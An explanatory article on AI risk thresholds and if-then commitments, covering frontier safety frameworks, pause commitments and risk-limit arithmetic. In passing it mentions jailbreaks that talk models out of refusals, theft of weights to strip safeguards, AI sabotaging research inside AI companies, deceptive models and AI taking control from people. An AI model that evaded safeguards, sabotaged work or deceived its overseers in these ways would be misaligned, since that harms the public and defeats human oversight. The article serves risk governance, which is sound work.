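# Capability thresholds, outcome-based thresholds and if-then commitments in AI risk management

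## What thresholds and if-then commitments are

In AI risk management, a threshold is a point set in advance at which a developer must examine a model more closely, add safeguards or stop work on it. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model meets a stated condition, specific safeguards will be in place, and development or release will wait until they are. The commitments cover severe risks, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published such commitments in their policies on severe risks, called frontier safety frameworks. Most of the commitments remain voluntary.

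### A commitment in full

A 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Holden Karnofsky gives a good worked example. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some chemical and biological weapons are fairly cheap to make for someone with the right training. Few people have that training, and very few of them want to use it this way. A model that could do the job of an expert adviser would make the expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

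Karnofsky's trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. He does not define "catastrophically damaging" precisely, but offers Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

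The ideal test would be an experiment that gives novices like this one basic equipment and the model, gives a second group everything except the model, and compares how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run it, since success means releasing a weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, studies in which a human expert on a chat line plays the part of a future model, or, most often, sets of biology and chemistry questions. Because the question sets are much easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous capability, and testers can rule it out. A model that does well may or may not have the capability, and confirming that it does takes a harder and more expensive test. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models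 with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

If the model has the capability, Karnofsky's commitment requires two safeguards. The developer may only offer the model in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. This is hard because users can often talk a model out of its refusals, which is called a jailbreak. The developer may also only store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Both requirements specify a result but not how to achieve it, so someone has to judge whether the developer has succeeded. For misuse, the judge is usually a red team, a group of people who try to break the safeguards, and for theft, developers rely on security guidelines from the research organisation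 RAND.

Because the commitment uses the word "store", a developer that starts on security only after it has finished training a model with the capability has already broken the commitment. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to leave a buffer, and probably to pause further development once tests indicate that the tripwire is near. If the safeguards are late, the developer should neither release nor keep the model until they are ready.

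Karnofsky wrote the example so that either a company or a regulator could adopt it, and he hoped that outside auditors and eventually regulation would enforce it. In the companies' own versions, most of the people who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient also run the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose.

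Karnofsky suggests that early, voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival that does not comply is close to building more capable models. A company can also amend its policy. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect, so outsiders are not guaranteed advance notice. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the amendments are small, but how firm a commitment is depends on the amendment rule as well as the trigger.

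### What a threshold can measure

Thresholds differ mainly in which step on the way to severe harm the developer measures. First, a developer uses computing power to train a model, and the model gains capabilities. Then someone uses those capabilities, or the model acts on its own, in a way that leads to disaster. Finally, people suffer the damage.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Compute is the easiest thing to measure, and a developer can calculate it before the training run begins. The only reason to use this measure is that larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and that harmless large models above it can give evaluators more work than they can handle. The Forum, an industry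 body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would use compute at best as a first filter.

A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do, such as Karnofsky's tripwire. Capability indicates danger more directly than compute does, but it doesn't account for how many people would try to misuse the model or what defences they would face.

Capability thresholds can also depend on how AI systems are used, how fast research is moving, and what a company expects from future models. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that people rely on so heavily that sabotage becomes plausible, which is partly a matter of use. Another concerns the pace of research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes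 or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. If a baseline year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective scale grows ninefold in that year. At double the rate, it grows by 9 × 9, or 81 times. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models.

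To set a scenario threshold, a developer lists outcomes it regards as intolerable, describes how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether the model being assessed would uniquely enable any of them. Meta published a framework of this kind in February 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that Meta's framework treats PhD-level biology as an enabling capability, one that matters because some scenario requires it. Meta then assesses the model in the form it plans to release, whether closed, limited or open for anyone to download.

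A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set one as a rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have long records to base it on. A risk estimate can account for how often people attempt an attack, which a capability finding leaves out. Suppose that *n* people a year seriously attempt an attack, and that a model raises each one's chance of success from *p* to *q*. The difference, *q* − *p*, is the uplift, and the model adds *n*(*q* − *p*) successful attacks a year. If *p* is 1 percent and *q* is 10 percent, then with five attempts a year the model adds 0.45 successful attacks a year, or about one every two years. With one attempt every twenty years, it adds one in roughly 220 years. Karnofsky's tripwire would give the same result in both cases. These figures are invented, and the problem with risk thresholds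 is that nobody has good real ones. The Frontier Model Forum cites the lack of historical data and the chance of unprecedented failures.

The last trigger in the chain, realised harm, takes effect only after an incident or measurable damage. Karnofsky concedes that reacting may work better than precommitment for risks that build up over many small incidents. The absence of demonstrated harm can also be a reason to loosen safeguards. Google's 2025 framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, allows weaker security for a model that resembles widely available ones which "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Decisions can also combine types of trigger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) justified urgency about safeguards by citing both an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that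 a coming model might cross a capability threshold.

Thresholds set earlier in the chain give developers more time to act but are less closely tied to actual harm. A developer that measures compute or capability gets a warning while it can still build safeguards, but it also gets false alarms and misses dangers that the proxy doesn't capture. Waiting for harm confirms that the danger is real, but the safeguards then come too late for the first victims. The case for early triggers therefore depends largely on how long safeguards take to build. Compute is easy to count and a disaster is hard to overlook, although investigators may disagree about how much the model contributed. Scenarios and risk, which fall between the two, are harder to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds, and they were the most common kind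 in early 2025. The Forum's members wrote many of the frameworks that use them, so its endorsement is not independent.

The phrase "outcome-based" is confusing because people use it for two different approaches. In developers' documents it usually refers to outcomes that someone imagines and assesses before release. The Frontier Model Forum also uses "outcome-focused" for the judgement, made before any harm occurs, of whether enough risk remains after safeguards to forbid release. Elsewhere "outcome-based" means waiting for an outcome to happen. One policy applies before harm and the other after it, so they need separate names: "scenario threshold" for the imagined outcome and "realised-harm trigger" for the actual one.

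### Which work stops

A developer can pause training, internal use or release. Pausing training keeps the developer from creating a more capable model. Pausing internal use stops its own staff and automated systems from working with an existing model, and pausing release keeps the model from the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly divides the company's precautions into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

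The dangers differ from stage to stage. Pausing a model's release keeps novices from using it for advice on weapons, but it doesn't stop thieves from stealing the weights or the model from sabotaging research at the company that built it. Anthropic expects the danger of such sabotage in the near term to be mainly inside major AI companies. Only halting training avoids creating the more capable model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

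Pauses at different stages of AI development are easy to confuse, as two accurate reports of 30 November 2026 show. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic postponed pre-training, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Neither measure halts internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for a slower pace but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A conditional pause is narrower than a general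 stop because it applies to a named stage of work and ends when the promised safeguards are ready.

### Origins and current frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. METR, which had been working out the idea with Karnofsky, published a primer a week later, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Karnofsky's paper, published later that year, calls such promises "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an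 earlier paper. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum surveyed its six members' frameworks in June 2025. Anthropic (2026) has since announced a rewritten policy that relies more on public goals than on binding triggers. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, still rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing tiers, the first time the company had given any model that rating.

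| Developer | Version or date | Tiers and triggers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Four thresholds: known types of chemical or biological weapon; novel types; AI able to sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | Planned safeguards for each; a promise to delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations that depend on competitors |
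| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | High: could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Critical: could introduce unprecedented new ones | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development |
| Google | Version 2.0, as of June 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | Security and deployment safeguards, which may depend on other developers adopting similar ones |
| Meta | As of June 2025 | Moderate, High and Critical, by potential to enable catastrophic scenarios | A judgement specific to closed, limited or open release |
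| Microsoft | As of June 2025 | Capability thresholds | Testing before deployment of whether safeguards effectively reduce harm |
| Amazon | As of June 2025 | Critical Capability Thresholds | A check that safeguards appropriately mitigate the risk, for example by stopping malicious users from reliably drawing out the capability |

The same term can mean different things at different companies. OpenAI uses "Critical" to grade a model's capability, so safeguards don't change the grade. Meta used it to describe the risk of releasing a model in a particular way, so the same model could fall into different tiers depending on how it was released.

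The frameworks also use different baselines for uplift. In the 2025 survey, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with the tools already available, which for Microsoft included models that anyone can download. Anthropic compared it with the world of 2023, and one of its current weapons thresholds still uses that baseline. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady, but a developer that uses one may fall behind rivals that don't. With a moving baseline, each new model can stay below the threshold by adding only a little to what the last one made possible, while the total danger keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and in 2025 it regarded the choice of baseline as an open question.

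## The case for capability thresholds with a promise to pause

Most of the people who made this case in 2023 and 2024 were also helping companies write their policies. Their argument starts from the size of the harm. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, and that would work for many harms from AI. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. The first cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of model, before losses grew too large. But an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) adds that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and may not have decades to do the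 same for AI. It concludes that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

A model must be able to help with an attack before anyone can use it in one, so a developer that tests for this ability early enough can act before there are victims. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, expected stronger signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before any catastrophe. He put the chance that Anthropic's first threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. He had designed much of the approach, and the figure is his judgement, with no calculation given. The time between a capability appearing and its misuse may also be short. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after releasing it, and users can make a finished model more capable with better prompts, tools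 or further training. Anthropic tried to allow for such improvements in its 2023 policy by counting a model as over the threshold if extra work could take it there for less than 1 percent of its training cost.

The interval is only useful if someone can detect the capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed testing both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do harm. Capability thresholds need only the first kind of test. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) thought that careful engineers could already run those tests reliably by training the model to do its best at the dangerous task. Nobody yet knew how to test a model's inclinations reliably. Bengio and colleagues were less confident about capability tests. They thought a test can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one,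 so developers need large safety margins.

People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model will be able to guide a novice through making a weapon within three years, and another thinks the chance is 2 percent. They are unlikely to agree on halting work today, but both can accept that a developer shouldn't release such a model without reliable safeguards. Karnofsky explains in his first Carnegie Endowment paper that the worried person expects the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while the sceptic expects it to bring little more than some testing. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR made the same appeal to people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, provided the tests are accurate enough. Bengio and colleagues wanted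 governments to use the same mechanism, with requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows.

A company also gives up little at first when it promises to pause without setting a date. Hubinger considered this a political advantage because companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have. If a pause would cost a company $1 billion, an executive who sees a 2 percent chance of needing one faces an expected cost of $20 million. The promise does require some work from the start. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it later reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

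The expected cost of the promise rises as the trigger gets closer. Once the executive is nearly certain that the pause is coming, that cost is close to the full $1 billion, and the company has a strong reason to amend its policy. An early promise therefore helps most if the company builds the safeguards while the expected cost is still low, or if someone outside the company can make it keep the promise. Karnofsky later came to favour public goals over binding triggers.

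### Choosing a tripwire

Karnofsky looked for tripwire capabilities that meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm beyond the dangers society already faces.
- Bringing the risk down could take safeguards that are expensive or slow to build. If a cheap fix exists, the developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, and needs no if-then commitment.
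- Without those safeguards, there is a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" chance of one that costs more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough for testers to design a limit eval from it, meaning the hardest test of the capability that anyone could feasibly run.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon. To keep his list short, Karnofsky mostly considered things that some human experts can already do, working through a computer.

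The damage condition rules out most candidates. Ideally, the safeguards would prevent enough damage to outweigh their downsides, including the delay to a model's benefits. Karnofsky had only rough, informal estimates, and he gave no probabilities for "nontrivial" or "substantial".

Limit evals are for models that already pass the easy question sets. A model that also passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but no remaining practical test could show this. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption.

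One of Karnofsky's six candidates is an AI model that dramatically speeds up the discovery of new and valuable software vulnerabilities, or of ways to exploit them. Software makers could use the same model to find and patch flaws, but flaws might turn up faster than defenders can release patches, or a state might steal the model and use it in secret. As an example of the damage, he cites the 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. If exploits like these became far more common and defences did not keep up, losses could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars a year.

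A developer whose model crossed this line might study whether it helps attackers or defenders more before releasing it widely or building a stronger one. If attackers gain more, the developer would need safeguards and security that hold up against state-backed groups. The limit eval would test whether vulnerability researchers find and exploit flaws much faster when given early access to the model and taught to use it well.

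This candidate meets two of the conditions well, since the test is clear and the safeguards are hard to build. But Karnofsky considered the case that it could cause very high damage weaker than for some of his other tripwires, partly because losses from major cyberattacks seemed to be falling. He was right to expect the capability fairly soon, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical less than two years later.

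His other candidates are the weapons adviser described earlier, help for state weapons programmes, broad cyber capabilities for middling states, much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. For persuasion, he thought the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model, because a ban would leave it to people willing to break the rules. Reaching a tripwire can therefore require a decision without a prior commitment to restrict the model.

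None of these candidates rests on the kind of evidence that regulators have in older industries. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) contrasts them with nuclear power, where US regulators assess a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. For AI, the models that would need assessing do not exist yet, and there are no past incidents to count. Developing mature methods could take decades, as it did elsewhere, and companies will not stop releasing products in the meantime. Karnofsky proposes that companies treat commitments like early software, publishing a rough version and improving it with use. He would judge companies partly on how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open. But frequent revision also lets a company weaken a promise under the guise of improving it, so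 outsiders have to read each change closely.

### How early the alarm must sound

Developers set the alarm below the dangerous level because they test only at intervals and safeguards take time to install. The size of the gap depends on how fast capabilities are growing. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every 4 months, the developer tests every 3 months, and the safeguards take 6 months to install. In the worst case, the model passes the alarm level just after a test. The developer finds out 3 months later and needs another 6 months to install the safeguards. In those 9 months the measure grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, so the developer must set the alarm at about one fifth of the dangerous level.

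If capability doubles every *d* months, tests come every *t* months and safeguards take *s* months, the alarm should be set at 2^(−(*t* + *s*)/*d*) times the dangerous level. Small changes in these assumptions change the alarm level a lot.

| Doubling time | Months between tests | Months to install safeguards | Growth before safeguards are ready | Alarm level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
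| 4 months | 3 | 6 | 4.8 times | 21% |
| 4 months | 1 | 6 | 3.4 times | 30% |
| 4 months | 3 | 12 | 13.5 times | 7% |
| 2 months | 3 | 6 | 22.6 times | 4% |
| 4 months | 3 | 0 (ready in advance) | 1.7 times | 59% |

The last row also describes a developer that stops making the model more capable as soon as the alarm sounds. The safeguards still take 6 months, but capability doesn't grow while staff install them, so the margin only has to cover the gap between tests. A promise to pause therefore lets a developer set the alarm at 59 percent of the dangerous level instead of 21 percent. An alarm at 21 percent would go off for many models that are nowhere near dangerous, which is a practical reason to pair a threshold with a pause. METR was already worried in 2023 that it might prove too hard to build tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms.

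Anthropic's 2023 policy worked roughly this way. It measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in technique. The company promised to test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to have its tests give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at the level of concern. Growth of just under fourfold between tests would leave a factor of about 1.5 for the training that continued while staff ran the next round. At ninefold growth a year, the example rate used earlier for Anthropic's research threshold, that remainder would last a little over two months and the whole sixfold buffer almost ten. At 81-fold growth a year, the whole buffer would last less than five months. The company relied on a pause in case its safeguards weren't ready by then.

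Other developers chose different margins. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind promised early-warning tests with an adequate buffer but gave no figure. All of these margins are less exact than they look, because a sixfold increase in effective compute might improve a model's laboratory advice slightly or greatly. If a capability improves sharply between two tests, it can exceed the buffer before the second test is run.

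Anthropic also set out what it would do if a test indicated that a model might be nearing a dangerous level of capability. If the security measures for that level were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. If the test had proved too cautious, the company could write a new one and resume training after updating its policy with the board's approval. Some provision of this kind is unavoidable because tests can produce false alarms, but it let the company decide that its own test had been wrong when it wanted to resume training.

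### A pause with a condition for ending it

By October 2023 a public campaign was calling for a pause in AI development. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy, supported the campaign's aims but thought its demand was too vague to adopt. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should get that condition written into company policies and then into law. He took people with no such condition to want a permanent stop. He sympathised with them but thought a stop was unrealistic for the time being, and suggested that even they could pursue one by pushing for thresholds so strict that no developer could meet them.

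Hubinger hoped that companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities, and that governments would then turn the promises into binding rules. Early on, tests would show that models are too weak to take control from people. Once models might be strong enough to do so, developers would have to show that they understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Until they could, they would not be allowed to build anything more capable, so they would move staff and money into the research that would let them continue. Hubinger preferred to start with companies because governments find it easy to act when most of an industry has accepted a standard and a few firms are ignoring it.

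This argument depends on government regulation. A reviewer who returned to the post at the start of 2025 doubted that voluntary policies would make any company pause alone until it reached a reasonable level of safety. They also noted that not even Anthropic had yet set requirements for the level after next, and saw little prospect of durable US regulation in time. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step of his plan. The title of his post is stronger than that plan supports, because a company can cancel a voluntary pause by changing its policy, and a legal pause would also bind its competitors.

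Christiano was more guarded. He guessed that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. A lasting, enforced global pause that included computing hardware would cut it further, but he saw little chance of one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure whether pausing large training runs in the West alone would help, because chips would keep accumulating, which would allow faster catch-up later, and some development would move to countries with weaker rules.

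### Racing up to the line

Critics objected that a conditional promise gives companies permission to race. They argued that promising to stop at a line implies that everything short of it is acceptable, and that developers have a commercial incentive to reach it first. Anthropic's 2023 policy described a similar approach in which, if all went to plan, the company would train models that only just triggered its capability warnings, then pause if its safeguards weren't ready. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023) argued that "responsible scaling" was a misleading name for work that might carry a 1 percent risk of extinction, and suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable to object to calling such a risk responsible.

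Karnofsky supported these policies but shared some of their critics' views. In 2023 he put the risk of a world run by AI with goals its makers never intended at between 10 and 90 percent, if developers built AI powerful enough to do this soon and on the current path. He wrote that, if it were up to him, the world would immediately pause larger training runs, key algorithmic research and production of the most useful chips. He backed conditional promises because he did not expect that pause and was wary of the weaker ones that might replace it. A ban on large training runs alone could lead to a burst of progress once it lifted, because chips and algorithms would have kept improving. He thought a US law against training beyond the current frontier would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, but he opposed a pause that rested on executive orders the next administration would probably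 cancel.

He replied to the charge of licensing that people who agree that certain conditions would justify a pause have not agreed that nothing else would. Once companies and governments accept that they must prepare for a pause, they can argue about moving the line. He also said that company policies would not be enough and that regulation should be stricter. Critics answered that he was compromising only with people less worried than himself, and that companies have more reason to pass a test than to be safe. METR revised its post after a month to reduce the danger of misunderstanding. It added that voluntary commitments would probably not contain the risks and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

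Whether the promises gave companies more freedom to develop AI depends on what would have happened without them. In 2023 no US law stopped these companies from training more capable models, so a promise to stop at a threshold could only restrict what they were already free to do. The objection holds if the promises led governments to adopt weaker rules than they otherwise would have. Karnofsky instead expected that a government ready to go further would treat industry practice as a minimum. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the promises, and neither side offered much evidence beyond its reading of politics.

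METR attached conditions to the escape clause for developers with less careful rivals. A developer would first have to exhaust other ways of stopping those rivals, and then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Having to admit this might deter a company from using the clause lightly. But the clause is most likely to apply during a race, when the promise to pause matters most.

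The critics have a stronger argument about speed. A capability threshold doesn't limit how fast a developer may approach it, and a fixed margin gives less time as progress accelerates. In the example above, a developer that halves its doubling time from 4 months to 2 has to lower its alarm from 21 percent of the dangerous level to 4 percent, unless it is willing to pause. Christiano suggested that governments could address speed directly by limiting how fast the effective compute of leading models grows. Tying tests to compute, as Anthropic did, makes them more frequent when training speeds up, but the security team still needs as many months to build its defences.

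## The case for thresholds set on risk and on intolerable outcomes

Besides speed, a capability threshold leaves out how many people would attempt an attack and how well their targets can defend themselves. Some researchers and companies therefore treat capability as a stand-in for harm and try to set the threshold closer to the harm, using either a risk threshold or a scenario threshold.

### Setting a limit on risk

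*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes a detailed case for risk thresholds. It gives the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A developer whose estimate is above the limit adds safeguards and estimates again.

Their main argument is that a risk threshold directly concerns harm to society. They observed that companies with capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood can restrict a model too early, for instance when the people who would misuse it have no access to it. A risk threshold can therefore justify looser rules as well as stricter ones.

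A limit on expected deaths or economic damage also holds cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. With separate capability thresholds, a company may accept far more danger from one than from the other without realising it. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal the mismatch. But a limit also commits the company before it sees the estimate. Once a company has built a model and wants to sell it, it has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

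Regulators in older industries already work with such limits, and Koessler and colleagues collected several of them.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below one in a million |
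| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year; acceptable below one in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above one in a billion a year; acceptable below one in 100 billion |

At the aviation limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would average one such failure every hundred years. Many industries, including UK nuclear power, use two limits. When a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

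Few regulators seem to have set these limits by systematically weighing costs and benefits, and most appear to have copied them from other industries or countries. The British and Swiss limits for an accident with the same death toll differ by a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators did attempt a calculation. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit society gets for each death it accepts, and measured that benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific advance.

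Whoever sets a risk limit must also decide which harms it covers and over what period. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Similarly, a limit on deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks should be stricter than a limit on all deaths from AI. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would leave out a weapons project that takes several years.

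### Campos's criticism

The absence of such limits was central to an early attack on the companies' policies. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first policy, Campos argued in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* that these policies lacked core components of basic risk management. Campos compared them with ISO 31000, a general international standard under which an organisation estimates a risk, compares the estimate with criteria it has already set, reduces the risk if necessary and repeats the process. Anthropic's policy started from capabilities instead. Campos thought this allowed companies to promise more than they delivered, and wanted them to build on existing risk management practice.

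The think tank IAPS made a similar request in milder terms. Its *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, and one of the paper's top recommendations was that AI companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

The main defence of the policies was practical. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published a day before Campos's post, Christiano argued that even preliminary policies make key protective measures urgent, and make a pause more likely if a company can't implement them quickly enough. Karnofsky's 2024 point that AI has no past accidents to count also weighs against relying on standard methods. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the frameworks did borrow from nuclear energy, finance and national security, which all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. This distinction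 addresses the severity of harm, but Campos's complaint was also about likelihood.

Campos was right that the companies had not said how much risk they would accept. A year later, Koessler and colleagues found that three companies had published capability thresholds, but none appeared to have a clear limit on risk. Whether companies could have followed Campos's advice depends on how well anyone can estimate the risk.

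### How far the estimates can be trusted

Suppose that people make 10 serious attempts a year at a certain kind of attack. A model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected number of extra deaths a year is

10 × (0.005 − 0.001) × 1,000 = 40.

Nobody would know the raised chance of success that precisely. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percent, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 90.

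An experiment would hardly narrow the range. Testers would need nearly 3,000 people in each of two groups to tell a success rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.1 percent, and they would still miss the difference one time in five. They also couldn't let anyone complete the real attack. Because there have been so few incidents, estimates have to come mostly from models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and what they would target, so neither can estimate the risk well alone.

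A company could also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the work so that no assessor controls the final figure. For a biological weapon, separate assessors might estimate how much a model helps an attacker form the idea, acquire the material, produce more of it, prepare it for use and release it. For example, if an attacker has a 25 percent chance of success at each of these five steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 0.1 percent. The table shows how that overall chance changes if the model raises the chance at every step.

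| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (without the model) | 0.10% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.24% | 15 |
| 35% | 0.53% | 43 |
| 40% | 1.02% | 93 |

Splitting the estimate among assessors makes it harder to manipulate, but it doesn't protect against a mistake they all make. If every assessor says 35 percent when the true figure is 40 percent, the final estimate is less than half what it should be.

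How much this uncertainty matters depends on the limit. If society would accept 100 extra expected deaths a year, every estimate from 0 to 90 is below the limit and nobody needs a better one. If the limit is 10, the same range doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable.

Limits borrowed from other industries would be far stricter than either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year down to one in 100 billion. The model in the example adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, which is 40,000 times the most permissive of these figures. To stay within that figure, the model could raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than one in ten million, and no test could detect so small a change. A regulator that copied such a limit would in effect forbid any model that might help an attacker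 at all. The comparison is imperfect, since those limits apply to particular hazardous activities and people use one AI model for many purposes around the world. Still, governments can't simply copy a number from another industry and would have to decide how much danger the benefits of AI are worth.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. It then maps the ways a model's capabilities could lead to harm and estimates the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding whether to train or release a model. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which general requirements to impose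 on power plants.

In the example, suppose the limit is 10 extra expected deaths a year. With 10 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. The capability threshold is then a 0.2 percent chance of success with the model's help. If there is only one attempt a year, the threshold rises to 1.1 percent, and if there are 100, it falls to 0.11 percent. The company is still uncertain about attackers, but it deals with that uncertainty when it sets the threshold. It can do so before it has a finished model to sell, which gives outsiders time to challenge its assumptions.

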